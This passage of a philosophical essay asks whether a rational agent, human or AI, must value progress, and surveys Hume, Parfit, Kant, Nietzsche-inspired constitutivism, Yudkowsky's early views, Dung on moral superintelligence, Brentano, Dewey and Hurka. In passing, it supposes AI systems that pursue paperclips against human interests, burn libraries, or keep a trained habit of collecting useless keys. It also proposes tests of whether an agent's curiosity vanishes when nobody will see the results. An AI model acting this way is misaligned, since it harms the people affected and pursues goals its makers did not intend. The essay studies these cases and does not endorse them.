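Cloos and colleagues argue that their agents weren't just replaying memorised examples, because the agents learned true facts about a world that was new to them. That is right, but an agent could also learn true facts while imitating a curious character, just as an actor playing a detective might solve a real crime.

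Better evidence would be exploration that continues when it serves no assigned task, earns no approval and requires the agent to give up something it prefers, judging by its other choices. Researchers could let the agent leave whenever it liked, and increase what it must give up from one preferred task per discovery to five or fifty. They would also need to remove other reasons for exploring, one at a time.

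| If the agent explores because of... | ...we would expect it to stop when... |
|---|---|
| a wish for approval | it believes nobody will see the results |
| some other goal | the results no longer help with that goal |
| a wish for particular answers | someone gives it those answers |
| a habit left over from training | perhaps never, even with nothing left to learn |
| a terminal interest in progress | nothing is left to learn there, and it then looks elsewhere |

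Habit is the hardest of these to rule out, since training can teach an agent to collect keys it doesn't need. An agent acting from habit would probably repeat the same few moves, such as reopening every file. An agent that wanted to learn should move on once it finished a subject, and find another method if the researchers blocked its usual one.

The result should also hold when the prompt is reworded, even if the new prompt describes the agent as dull and easily satisfied. If the interest disappeared with a new prompt, it would look more like a role. But it might have been real if it disappeared only after more training, because training can change goals as well as create them.

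None of the experiments so far meets all these conditions. The island would be a good place to start, since its agents already learn things nobody asked them to learn. The researchers could add a boat, tell the agents they may leave for good at any time, and see how many stay to finish their experiments.

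## Must a rational agent value progress?

Some of the island agents stopped running experiments and spent their time arranging blocks into pictures. If rationality requires agents to value progress, these agents made a reasoning error when they lost interest, and it should be possible to identify the error. Philosophers have offered several arguments that might do so. Most of these philosophers had something other than progress in mind, so even a sound argument might show that rationality requires something else.

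### Hume and the man who ignores Tuesdays

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would have said that a rational agent need not value progress. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason discovers what is true and what causes what. A desire isn't a claim about the world, so it can't be false. A person can be wrong about whether the thing they want exists or how to get it, but if they have the facts right, no terminal goal is contrary to reason. Hume notoriously said this was true even of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

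On this view, the builder, which gave up mathematics because it thought mathematics would no longer improve factories, made a mistake only if that belief was false.

Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a counterexample to Hume. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit rules out every false belief that might explain the man's choices. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt as much as on any other day, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. He still prefers a very painful operation on Tuesday to a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is plainly irrational, so a theory on which only beliefs and means can be irrational must leave something out.

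A follower of Hume can reply that the man's preferences predictably work against each other, which is a criticism that doesn't judge his goals. On Monday he would pay £1 to swap Wednesday's mild operation for Tuesday's agonising one. But once Tuesday arrives he cares about pain in the normal way, so when the surgeon starts, he would pay £100 to swap back. He ends up with the original operation and £101 less. An agent that never cares about progress does not have this problem.

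Parfit would say that the man's real fault is making an arbitrary distinction, since nothing about Tuesdays explains why pain should matter less then. Even if that is right, the man's indifference looks arbitrary only because he cares about pain on the other six days. An AI that wanted new theorems every day except Tuesday would have the same fault. The builder does not have this fault, because it treats all days and all theorems alike.

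Parfit's example may show that some terminal goals are open to rational criticism. To extend that criticism to the builder, someone would have to show that the growth of knowledge gives every agent a reason to care about it, as Parfit thought agony does. This is much harder to show than it is for agony, because almost everyone minds their own agony, while many sensible people don't care whether topology advances.

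Philosophers often distinguish instrumental rationality, the ability to choose good means, from substantive rationality, the ability to recognise which ends are worth having. Wright and Sparks (2023) argue in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that AI agents need both. They say that a machine with sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, but redefining "intelligent" wouldn't change how well the machine plans. They also ask researchers to design machines differently, which would hardly be necessary if every capable machine came to recognise worthwhile ends by itself.

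### Kant on neglected talents

Immanuel Kant came closer to arguing for progress. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man with a talent that could make him useful in many ways. The man is comfortable, though, and would rather enjoy himself than go to the trouble of developing it. Kant's argument against him goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to act on a principle if you couldn't will that everyone act on it.
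2. A world in which everyone neglected their talents could exist.
3. But a rational being necessarily wills the development of its capacities, because they are useful to it for all sorts of possible purposes.
4. So a rational being couldn't will that everyone neglect their talents.
5. So it is wrong for the man to neglect his.

The reason Kant gives for developing one's capacities is that they are useful. Omohundro and Bostrom give much the same reason for expecting AIs to improve themselves, but they don't claim that every rational being must do so. Usefulness for possible purposes is too weak to support Kant's "necessarily". Suppose a skill takes effort $c$ to learn and would be worth $v$ to someone who turned out to need it, which has probability $p$. Learning it makes sense when

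$$pv>c$$

If learning Portuguese takes 10 units of effort and would be worth 200 units to someone who needed it, it is worth learning when the chance of needing it is above 5%. People at twenty have little idea what they will want at fifty, so a broad education is good insurance. An AI that is certain it will only ever want paperclips can put the chance of needing most skills close to zero.

Nobody can develop every capacity anyway. A boy who trains as a sumo wrestler gives up his chance of becoming a jockey.

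Kant later gave a different reason. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he said that people owe it to themselves, as beings who can set their own ends, to develop their powers. On this view, doing so is a way of respecting one's own rational nature. He denied that the duty rests on the advantages of development, since a simple life might satisfy a person's natural needs better.

This is more than an instrumental argument, but it requires much less than endless progress. Kant thought the duty left people free to decide which powers to develop and how far. Someone could fulfil it by becoming a good doctor and still spend every evening playing cards. The duty also concerns an agent's own powers, so it wouldn't require an already highly capable mind to keep extending mathematics.

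It isn't clear that the duty would apply to an AI. Katsafanas explains in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will* that, in the Kantian theory, self-conscious agents can check their impulses and freely decide which to act on. The builder might be unable to check its desire for factories in this way. Wright and Sparks think that machines don't have the freedom Kant had in mind and may never have it.

Even an AI that can choose its own goals might see its mind as only a tool for making paperclips, and willingly replace it with a machine that makes them better. Some Kantians would answer that paperclips matter to the AI only because it chose them, so it must value the power of choice that made them matter. But parents don't usually think their choice to love their children is what makes the children matter. The AI could likewise think that paperclips matter in their own right and that its choices don't.

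### Drives that look for resistance

Constitutivists try to derive requirements from the nature of action itself. Someone who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate isn't playing chess, so the aim of checkmate sets a standard for anyone who does play. If action had an aim in the same way, every agent would be subject to a standard just by acting.

Paul Katsafanas wants this approach to justify claims that are both universal and authoritative. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains that a universal claim applies to all agents, and an authoritative one applies to them whatever their preferences, goals and characters. A rational requirement to value progress would need both properties.

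Constitutivists disagree about what the aim of action is. *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Katsafanas's 2013 book of the same name, counts David Velleman's and Christine Korsgaard's accounts among the most prominent. For Velleman, the aim is self-understanding, since he thinks people tend to do what makes sense to them given who they think they are. This would commit every agent to wanting some knowledge, but not much, since a man who has eaten the same lunch for thirty years already understands what he is doing when he eats it.

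Katsafanas takes a more demanding aim from Nietzsche. In simplified form, he argues:

1. Drives motivate human action.
2. A drive aims at its own expression, and not just at a particular result.
3. A drive can go on expressing itself only while there is resistance to overcome.
4. So anyone who acts from a drive aims to meet and overcome resistance, which Nietzsche called the will to power.
5. An action's aim sets a standard of success for it.
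6. So every agent, just by acting, has a commitment to valuing the overcoming of resistance.

The difference between a drive and an ordinary desire is easiest to see in sport. A desire for a sandwich ends once you eat one, but a competitive tennis player who wins a match soon wants another, and would be bored by an opponent who couldn't return the ball. Katsafanas thinks all our drives are like this to some degree, even when we are focused entirely on the result.

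Critics reply that ordinary desires explain most actions more simply, and that people often try to avoid resistance. Katsafanas could say that a woman who takes the lift instead of the stairs is saving her energy for difficulties she cares about more. That explanation is less convincing if she then goes to bed without attempting anything difficult.

If he is right about people, overcoming resistance could lead to progress, because a task offers less resistance once someone has mastered it, and they have to find a harder one. But there are other ways to keep a task difficult. A chess player can give away her queen at the start of each game, and a gardener can clear the same weeds every spring. A burglar who defeats better and better locks becomes more skilled, but few people would call his career progress without qualification.

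Katsafanas bases his argument on human psychology, which makes it difficult to apply to AI. Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, which gives them a reason to avoid obstacles that delay reward. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 when it is ten steps away. An agent trained this way would usually choose the open door over the locked one. An agent trained to seek learning progress would behave more like the tennis player, but its designer's choice of reward would explain this better than the nature of action would.

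Katsafanas could refuse to call something without drives an agent, but he would then need to explain why not being an agent should matter to it.

### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch made this into a general objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose a constitutivist proves that anyone without a certain aim isn't an agent. A person could reply that they are happy to be a "shmagent", which is like an agent but without that aim. To show that this is a mistake, the constitutivist would need to give them a reason to be an agent, and the definition of agency doesn't supply one.

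Someone who moves chess pieces for the pleasure of making patterns isn't playing chess. It doesn't follow that they ought to start.

Constitutivists answer that people cannot opt out of agency as they can opt out of chess. Someone who has stopped playing chess can still ask whether it is worthwhile, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do.

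Enoch replied that being unable to leave a practice doesn't give anyone a reason to care about its aims. Suppose someone locked you in a room and made you play chess for the rest of your life. You could still ask whether winning mattered, and you might sensibly play badly. Similarly, it still makes sense to ask whether the aims of agency matter, even if only an agent can ask.

For an AI, the constitutivists' answer depends heavily on which aim they have in mind. The builder certainly deliberates, since it weighs evidence, compares plans and chooses between them, so it probably can't avoid whatever aims deliberation requires. Those might include having beliefs that fit the evidence and not defeating its own plans. They don't seem to include a love of difficulty, because the builder can deliberate about how to make everything easier. An inescapable aim is likely to be too minimal to require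 progress. The will to power is a more substantial aim, but an agent can apparently do without it.

Engineers could also build Enoch's shmagent, a system that wins wars and runs companies but never seeks resistance for its own sake. Even if Katsafanas declined to call its behavior "action", the people relying on it would still get what they wanted.

*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is a form of Aristotelianism in new terminology. Aristotelians judge a thing by the standards of its kind, as we judge a knife by how well it cuts. If that is right, constitutivism might give even less reason to value progress, because an AI could belong to a different kind from humans. A paperclip-maker, for example, could be excellent by the standards of its kind if it made a great many paperclips.

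### If nobody knows what matters

Yudkowsky, who now argues that an AI could pursue almost anything, once thought that reason alone could lead one to seek greater intelligence. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. Yudkowsky (1998) had already set out the reasoning on a mailing list:

1. Start with no goals at all.
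2. Either nothing has value or something does.
3. If nothing has value, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect the decision.
4. We can therefore act as if something has value, though we don't know what.
5. A superintelligence is the best way to find out what has value, and it will act on what it finds.
6. So creating a superintelligence is worthwhile.

We can write the reasoning as a calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that something has value, and let $V(a)$ be the value of action $a$ if something does. The expected value of the action is

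$$p\,\mathbb{E}[V(a)]+(1-p)\times 0$$

The second term is zero for every action, so the action that is best if something has value is best overall, for any $p$ above zero, however small.

This clever argument does not depend on any prior opinion about what is valuable. Even if it works, it supports becoming more intelligent only as a means of finding out what matters and acting on it. An agent that found the answer early might then have no reason to become more intelligent. In his account of the will to think, Land also called for more intelligence as a guide to values, but he wanted the pursuit of intelligence to continue without such a stopping point.

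The argument leaves out the possibility that progress is bad. Unlike the possibility that nothing matters, this one affects what an agent should do. If the growth of intelligence would destroy most of what has value, then something has value and creating a superintelligence is a terrible idea. Yudkowsky excluded this possibility by assuming that a superintelligence would do what was right.

Suppose instead that it does right with probability $q$. Let the result be worth 100 if it does right and 0 if it doesn't, and let a future without superintelligence be worth 40. Creating it is better only if

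$$100q>40$$

so $q$ has to be above 40%. If a superintelligence that did wrong could make things worse than nothing, at −100, then $q$ would have to be above 70%. A person who truly has no idea what matters is in no position to say that the chance is high enough. They might prefer to find out more in ways that they could reverse.

The FAQ's later claim that an AI could start with no goals and reason its way to one also has a problem. In *Real meaning of life has been found*, an online discussion started by someone who still accepts the argument, a commenter asked why an AI with no goals would do the calculation at all. An AI whose only goal was to do the calculation would have no reason to care about the answer. The comment is hard to rebut, because an AI with no goals would not even prefer true conclusions to false ones.

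The 1998 message suggests where the missing goal came from. Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have the same answers for every observer. If they didn't, he wrote, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if they did. That was a respectable thing to want, but it was a goal he already had. An agent that wanted to make paperclips and didn't share his goal could accept the dilemma and keep making paperclips.

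Yudkowsky gradually abandoned the argument. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traces the change to about 2000, when he realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could have answered that respecting their preferences would then not be especially right. But they would still have a motive to oppose his project, so he started to consider what an AI should do if it found no values by pure logic.

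Their preferences also upset the calculation. If $W(a)$ measures how well an action satisfies what people want when nothing has objective value, then someone who cares about this would have to calculate

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[V(a)]+(1-p)\,W(a)$$

Suppose creating a superintelligence would gain 10 if something had objective value but lose 10, measured by people's own preferences, if nothing did. Creating it would then be worthwhile only if $p$ was above one half, whereas in the original argument any $p$ above zero was enough.

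By January 2002, Yudkowsky was calling the FAQ "substantially outdated". In another message on the mailing list, he wrote that answering the question of life's meaning requires understanding how evolution came to build organisms that ask it, rather than organisms content with their built-in goals. An AI might well be content with the goals built into it.

Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* gives a fuller retraction. He had treated utility as a substance that a meaningless world lacks, but equal outcomes cancel out whether each is worth 0 or 100. He had also thought of "should" as something that would compel any mind that worked out what it should do, and had assumed without argument that this was what people mean by "right".

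### Would a superintelligence care about what it discovered?

Moral realists believe there are objective facts about what is good. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover those facts as it discovers facts about prime numbers. If it discovered that everyone ought to promote the growth of knowledge, would it then do so?

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers two reasons to think that a superintelligence would be moral. One comes from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. As Dung reports their argument, humans can reconsider whether their goals make sense, so a mind that surpasses humans at everything should be able to do so too. It could then recognise that making paperclips isn't worth a lifetime's work. Müller and Cannon reject orthogonality only for the kind of intelligence that an AI would need to threaten humanity's existence.

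The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that moral and non-moral learning may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths among other evidence. If so, engineers might find it hard to remove an AI's responsiveness to moral considerations without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral.

Dung answers that an ability is different from a motive. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and give flawless advice, yet not want to follow it. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but refuse to change them, as the cube-maker would. Similarly, an AI could understand exactly why Hardy loved pure mathematics without wanting to do any.

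People do sometimes change their deepest goals, and Dung offers two explanations for why an AI might not. First, he suggests that humans may not really change their final goals if these are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. This view of final goals seems too narrow, because people have starved themselves for political causes. Second, he suggests that processes independent of an AI's reasoning may determine its goals in a way that isn't true of humans. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose. Dung uses "goal" here to describe a pattern of behaviour, and even this pattern may differ from what the reward was meant to encourage, as it did with the agent that collected useless keys.

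The other reason to expect a moral superintelligence comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. He combines realism with the views that moral truths are knowable and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it (moral internalism). On these views, a superintelligence would know the moral truths, judge that it ought to follow them, and therefore want to.

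None of these views is eccentric. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. He doesn't say how many accepted both, and from the percentages alone the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism.

Internalism also comes in weaker forms. Some internalists say only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Others say that stronger desires can override this motivation. A superintelligence could be psychologically abnormal, or could want to make paperclips more than it wants to act morally.

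Even the strong form gives little reassurance, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment and doesn't rule out harmful behaviour. Consider a professor of ethics who lectures brilliantly on why cruelty is wrong but is cruel whenever it suits him. A strong internalist can accept that such people could exist, but she would say that he isn't making a genuine moral judgment when he calls cruelty wrong. Similarly, if an AI wrote a superb defence of the value of knowledge and then burned down every library, she would say that it hadn't sincerely judged knowledge to be valuable.

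Dung's reply therefore works against both arguments, but he leaves open whether some abilities can be learned only by systems with certain goals. Engineers can train an AI to win a video game using very simple rewards, but nobody knows whether such rewards would be enough for all the complicated tasks a superintelligence could do. Learning is already difficult when rewards are too rare, and rewarding curiosity is one way around this. If broad intelligence could develop only in systems that loved learning, every superintelligence might love learning, at least at first. But this would be a fact about how minds develop, and a mind that later lost its love of learning would not necessarily have reasoned badly.

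### Goals that need investigation

A more recent argument is meant to avoid the problem of motivation by starting with what the AI already wants. "Make paperclips" describes a goal fairly completely, whereas "promote human flourishing" refers to something that people don't yet fully understand. An AI with the second goal has to investigate what flourishing is, just as a doctor who wants to cure a disease has to investigate its cause.

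The investigation could change the AI's behaviour a great deal. An AI built in 1800 might have accepted slavery, as its makers did. If it wanted people to flourish, it could have studied what slavery did to them and found that its own goal required it to oppose the practice. This change wouldn't have required a new terminal goal, or facts that create desires by themselves.

This is a good argument for expecting some AIs to reason about values. It is also compatible with orthogonality, since an AI that wanted only paperclips would not need to investigate flourishing. And an AI could take "flourishing" to mean whatever its trainers rewarded under that name, without asking whether they were right.

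The argument also assumes that there is something definite to discover. "Jade", unlike "water", turned out to refer to two substances. If "flourishing" likewise covers several things, such as pleasure, achievement and close friendships, research could describe each in detail without establishing how much of one is worth giving up for another.

An AI with such a goal would have reason to learn as long as its questions stayed open, which could be a very long time because people and their circumstances keep changing. But it would be learning for the sake of human flourishing, so its work wouldn't be human-independent.

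An AI that wanted to do whatever is most worth doing would have the most open-ended goal of this kind, and it might have no special concern for humans. To find out what is most worth doing, it would need to study ethics, and perhaps physics and the nature of consciousness. If it discovered that the answer was endless improvement, it would devote itself to progress. But moral realism alone doesn't make that answer more likely than others. The AI might instead discover that the absence of suffering matters most, in which case it could stop once no creature suffered and none ever would.

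## Can progress be good apart from what it leads to?

An AI that wanted to do what is most worth doing would have to work out whether progress is good in itself or only because of what it leads to. A new vaccine is good mainly because people who would have fallen ill stay healthy. If the disease had never existed, they would be just as healthy, though nobody would have made progress against it. Anyone who values progress for its own sake has to say that something good would be missing without the disease.

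### Wanting something for its own sake

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that people can't choose everything for the sake of something else, because then their reasons would go on forever and their desire would be empty. Suppose a woman saves money to buy a boat, wants the boat for fishing, and fishes because she enjoys it. If she wanted enjoyment only as a means to something else, and that only as a means to another thing, and so on forever, nothing would make the saving worthwhile.

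The argument shows that a person with any reason to act wants at least one thing for its own sake. It doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing, or that each person wants only one. Progress could be one of the things people want for their own sake.

Progress can hardly be the only thing that is good in itself, because progress is change for the better, and something besides the change has to make the later state better. A doctor who says her patient is making progress must think that health is better than illness. If neither health nor anything it made possible had value, the patient's recovery would not be progress. Getting better could still have value of its own, in addition to the value of being well, and this is the claim that needs defending.

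### Leibniz and Lessing on pursuit

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that happiness requires endless progress to new pleasures and new perfections. In *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World*, a note from 1689 or 1690 that Donald Rutherford translated in 2014, he claimed that staying in the same state, however elevated, would bring "no pleasure, only a stupor". He thought the universe matures like a plant or an animal, but never becomes fully mature or declines. He also thought that God must not create the most perfect state all at once, because nothing could change after that.

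A world can improve forever without becoming infinitely good. The Leibniz scholar Lloyd Strickland explains that Leibniz counted a quality as a perfection only if it has a highest degree, so numerical size is not a perfection because there is no largest number. Suppose the world covers half the remaining distance to perfection every century. It would be halfway there after one century and 99.9% of the way after ten, and it would keep improving forever without reaching perfection. But the improvements would soon be too small for anyone to notice, so they might not prevent the stupor.

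Leibniz's reason for wanting progress also depends on what it leads to. If people need change because they can't enjoy anything without it, change is a means to pleasure. A being that never got bored, like the cheesecake-eater, wouldn't need change.

In 1778, the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him a choice. God's right hand held all truth, and his left held only the drive to seek truth, on the condition that Lessing would always be mistaken. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left hand, since pure truth was for God alone.

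Lessing's view goes beyond a love of progress. He was willing to search without any guarantee of improvement, since a seeker who is always mistaken might never get closer to the truth. He also argued that searching expands people's powers, while possessing the truth makes them lazy and proud. On that argument, the search is partly a means to a more active mind.

People doing a crossword don't want anyone to tell them the answers, and the prover might likewise want to discover its theorems itself. Lessing's choice of the search for truth over the truth itself makes sense for truths that are like crossword answers. But if the truth is how to cure a sick child, almost everyone would choose to be given the truth.

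### Dewey's burglar

The American philosopher John Dewey wrote in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) that growth itself is the only moral end. He had already applied a similar idea to schools in "Preparation, Unfolding, and Formal Discipline", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). There he wrote that education should aim at every stage to increase the pupil's capacity to grow, and contrasted this with the idea that childhood is a preparation for adult life.

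Critics objected that a burglar can grow too, since with practice he may become a great expert, so Dewey needed to say which direction growth should take. In *Experience & Education* (1938), Dewey agreed that burglars, gangsters and corrupt politicians can become better at what they do, but he asked whether growing in that direction promotes or hinders growth in general. Some experiences make people callous, and others make them so skilled at one routine that they get stuck in a rut. Dewey left readers to decide whether burglary has effects like these.

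Most burglars probably fail Dewey's test, if only because prison limits their opportunities to grow. But suppose one is never caught, and he studies metallurgy to understand safes, art history to know what to steal, and three languages to sell it abroad. He may be growing in more directions than an honest clerk who has done the same job for thirty years. Robbing people is still wrong, and nothing about his own growth explains why. Dewey could reply that burglary hinders the victims' growth, but he would then have to explain why one person's growth gives another person a reason to care about it.

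Dewey's view also runs into Aristotle's problem. Dewey wrote that we can judge an experience's value only by "what it moves toward and into". If an experience leads to further experiences that we can also judge only by what they lead to, we never reach anything that gives the series its value.

He avoided this problem when he explained why he preferred democracy to autocracy. He thought democracy gives more people a better quality of experience. That is a good reason, but it treats the quality of experience as valuable, so growth is no longer the only end.

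### Is it better to rise than to fall?

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist, made a more modest claim, which leaves room for other goods. He held that a process that goes from worse to better is preferable to the reverse, even if both contain the same total good. Suppose the days of one family's five-day holiday are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another family has the same days in reverse order. Both holidays add up to 15, but Brentano would prefer the one that improves.

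Many people would agree with him, but the order of the days may affect how good each day is. A family that expects better weather tomorrow enjoys today more, and one that finishes on a good day goes home happier. To test the principle fairly, we have to include the hope and the happy memories in the five numbers. Once we do, it is less clear that the order still matters.

Chisholm (1986) explains in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* that Brentano tried to make ethics objective through a theory of emotions and desires, without relying on practical reason. Brentano thought that one thing is better than another if it is correct to prefer it, and that people can sometimes just see that a preference is correct. He therefore has little to say to someone who compares the two holidays carefully and sees no difference.

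In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), David Velleman argued that the value of a life is more than the sum of how well it goes at each moment. He compared two people who each have ten troubled years of marriage and are happy afterwards. One divorces and finds happiness with someone else, while the other works through the trouble and builds a happier marriage on it. Year by year, the two lives could be equally good. Velleman thought the person who saved the marriage had the better life, because the bad years had not gone to waste.

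Both lives rise by the same amount, so the rise can't explain the difference. If Velleman is right, it matters how the earlier parts of a life contribute to the later ones. This is a reason to learn from misfortune, but not to value every improvement. Velleman also thought that a life can have this kind of value only if the creature living it can care about its life as a whole, which he thought a cow can't do.

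In *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016) considers whether a change can have value of its own. In one example, someone secretly tinkers with a man named Geert's brain, causing him to sincerely renounce his racist views. Geert did nothing to bring this about, so in one sense he has made no moral progress. Rønnow-Rasmussen is still inclined to say that the world has made some, and he suggests that some of the value may lie in correcting an error, as well as in the better state that follows.

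He makes this suggestion tentatively and admits that his reasons are purely intuitive. We can test it by imagining that Geert had never been racist. There would then be no correction, so that world would lack whatever value the correction had. If that value were large enough, it would be better for Geert to have been racist first.

### What a bonus for progress would reward

Some arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose a life or a history has stages worth $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$. Each step up earns a bonus of $k$ for every unit gained, and each step down costs $k$ for every unit lost. When we add up the steps, everything between the first stage and the last cancels out:

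$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i+k\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i+k(x_n-x_1)$$

The improving holiday is therefore worth $15+4k$ and the declining one $15-4k$. For any positive $k$, the improving holiday is better, as Brentano held, but the formula has other consequences.

| Stages | Sum | Bonus | Value if $k=0.5$ | Value if $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | $4k$ | 17 | 23 |
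| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 15 | $-4k$ | 13 | 7 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 | 15 | $4k$ | 17 | 23 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 | $5k$ | 16.5 | 24 |
| −10, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | $15k$ | 11.5 | 34 |

The formula gives a steady rise the same bonus as a path that declines most of the time, as long as both start and end at the same levels. This is a strange way to value progress, because the bonus only adds weight to the last stage and takes weight from the first. Someone who cared only about how things begin and end would use the same formula.

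When $k$ is more than 1, making the first day worse raises the total, because each unit lost that day takes 1 from the sum but adds $k$ to the bonus. With $k=2$, a family's holiday would count as better if they spent the first day in hospital and the other days stayed the same.

Keeping $k$ below 1 helps less than it seems to, because the result depends on how we divide up time. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 when we count in days, so that rising by one unit is worth half a unit for a day. Now suppose only the first hour gets worse by one unit. This takes away 1/24, or about 0.04, but adds 0.5 to the bonus. The formula would therefore rate any holiday higher if its first hour were made worse in this way.

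A defender of progress could change the formula so that gains receive a bonus and losses carry no penalty. The path would then matter, but 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 would receive a bonus of $6k$ and the steady rise only $4k$, so losing value in order to regain it would increase the bonus. The defender could instead give a larger bonus for several small steps than for one big one. A scientist who had made four discoveries would then have a reason to announce them one at a time, even if people needed all four now.

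The safest option is to use Brentano's principle only to break ties. The improving holiday would then count as better than the declining one, but the principle would never justify choosing a disaster. However, progress for its own sake would also never justify giving up any other good, however small. An AI that valued progress in this way would behave almost exactly like one that didn't value it for its own sake at all.

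### The wine that nobody drinks

A series that never stops rising creates another problem. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a 1983 puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock about when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine should drink it. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever.

*some cute philosophical puzzles about rational choice*, an online discussion, describes a wine that becomes twice as good every day. A mortal owner should drink it before dying. An immortal owner has a harder choice, because every day there is a good reason to wait until tomorrow. But an owner who always waits never drinks the wine, which is the worst possible result.

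Philosophers and decision theorists have suggested several ways out. One is to add some risk. Suppose the wine is worth $n$ after $n$ days, and there is a 1% chance each day that the bottle will break. Waiting another day is worthwhile only while

$$0.99\,(n+1)>n$$

so the owner should drink the wine once it is worth 99. But this doesn't work if the wine doubles in value every day, because waiting then multiplies its expected value by 1.98. After a thousand days of waiting, the chance that the bottle is still intact is about 1 in 23,000, and the calculation still recommends waiting. A commenter in *kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, another online discussion, describes a gambler with the same problem. He always plays one more round because each round maximises his expected utility, until he has lost everything.

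Another suggestion is that nothing can be worth more than some fixed amount to anyone. If the wine's value rises toward 100 without ever reaching it, closing half the remaining gap each day, an owner who drinks it after ten days gives up less than 0.1. There is still no best day to drink it, but the owner can easily avoid a bad one.

The owner could also decide in advance how good the wine must be before drinking it. The owner would then get to drink it, but any standard is arbitrary, because a slightly higher one would have given a better drink. It is also unclear why a maximiser would keep to the plan when the day came. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne showed in a 2004 paper that the ability to make binding commitments can save perfectly rational agents from sure losses in some puzzles with infinitely many decisions. An owner who could make such a commitment would get to drink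 the wine, though no date would be the best one to commit to.

All these solutions assume the wine is worth nothing until someone drinks it. A collector who loves having a cellar that gets better every year may lose nothing by leaving the bottle closed. But someone who only wants to drink the wine waits each day for the sake of a later day that never comes, which is very close to Aristotle's empty desire. The AI lineages that kept putting off making paperclips would have the same problem if their competition never ended.

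The puzzle is therefore a warning to people who value progress for its results. If every generation invests everything in a better future, no generation gets to enjoy that future. Someone who values progress for its own sake can be happy with this, but so far we have seen only that such a preference is coherent.

### Valuing the level reached

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) explains the appeal of development differently. Hurka thinks that a good human life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as those for knowledge and for achieving difficult aims. Like Kant, who thought people owe it to themselves to develop their talents, he starts from the kind of being a person is. But Hurka values how much perfection people achieve and gives no special value to rising from a low level.

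Suppose one mind rises through levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while another stays at level 5. If we add up the levels, the rising mind gets 15 and the constant mind gets 25. If we also add a bonus of $k$ for each level gained, the rising mind has the higher total when $k$ is above 2.5. Leibniz would presumably say that the constant mind was in a stupor. But if it understands everything the rising mind will eventually learn, and still takes pleasure in understanding it, its life doesn't seem worse.

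As Rønnow-Rasmussen points out, one person can make more moral progress than another without being morally superior. A cruel man who has become merely rude has made more progress than a kind woman who has become slightly kinder, but she is still the better person.

Perfectionists can still recommend endless progress. Hurka thinks people should promote as much perfection as they can, so if knowledge has no highest level, there will always be a reason to learn more. But progress is then only a means to the better state of knowing more, and a perfectionist who could start at the higher level would have no need to work up to it.

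One objection is that a woman who spends ten years learning Chinese seems to have something that a woman who wakes up speaking it does not. Hurka can explain this, because he counts achieving difficult aims as a perfection. But an achievement can be difficult without involving progress. A tennis champion who stays at the top for ten years has done something very difficult, even if she never gets better.

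Hurka's theory is about human nature, so applying it to an AI would mean deciding which of the AI's capacities are central to what it is. Plausible candidates include the capacity for knowledge and the capacity to do what its makers want.

### Can facts show that progress is good?

Faith in progress was common in nineteenth-century Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress, many thinkers gave it up after the world wars, the Holocaust and the use of nuclear weapons. Some now want to revive the idea. Wilkinson (2025) argues in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Progress* that political theorists should take it up again.

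Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher and logician, argued in a 1988 essay that progress is a myth. Niiniluoto (2011), in *Progress by Enlightenment*, explains that von Wright saw progress as a value concept, so no list of facts about higher literacy, higher incomes and better drains could prove the modern faith in progress right. Von Wright thought the only measure of progress was how well people thrive in the conditions they live in.

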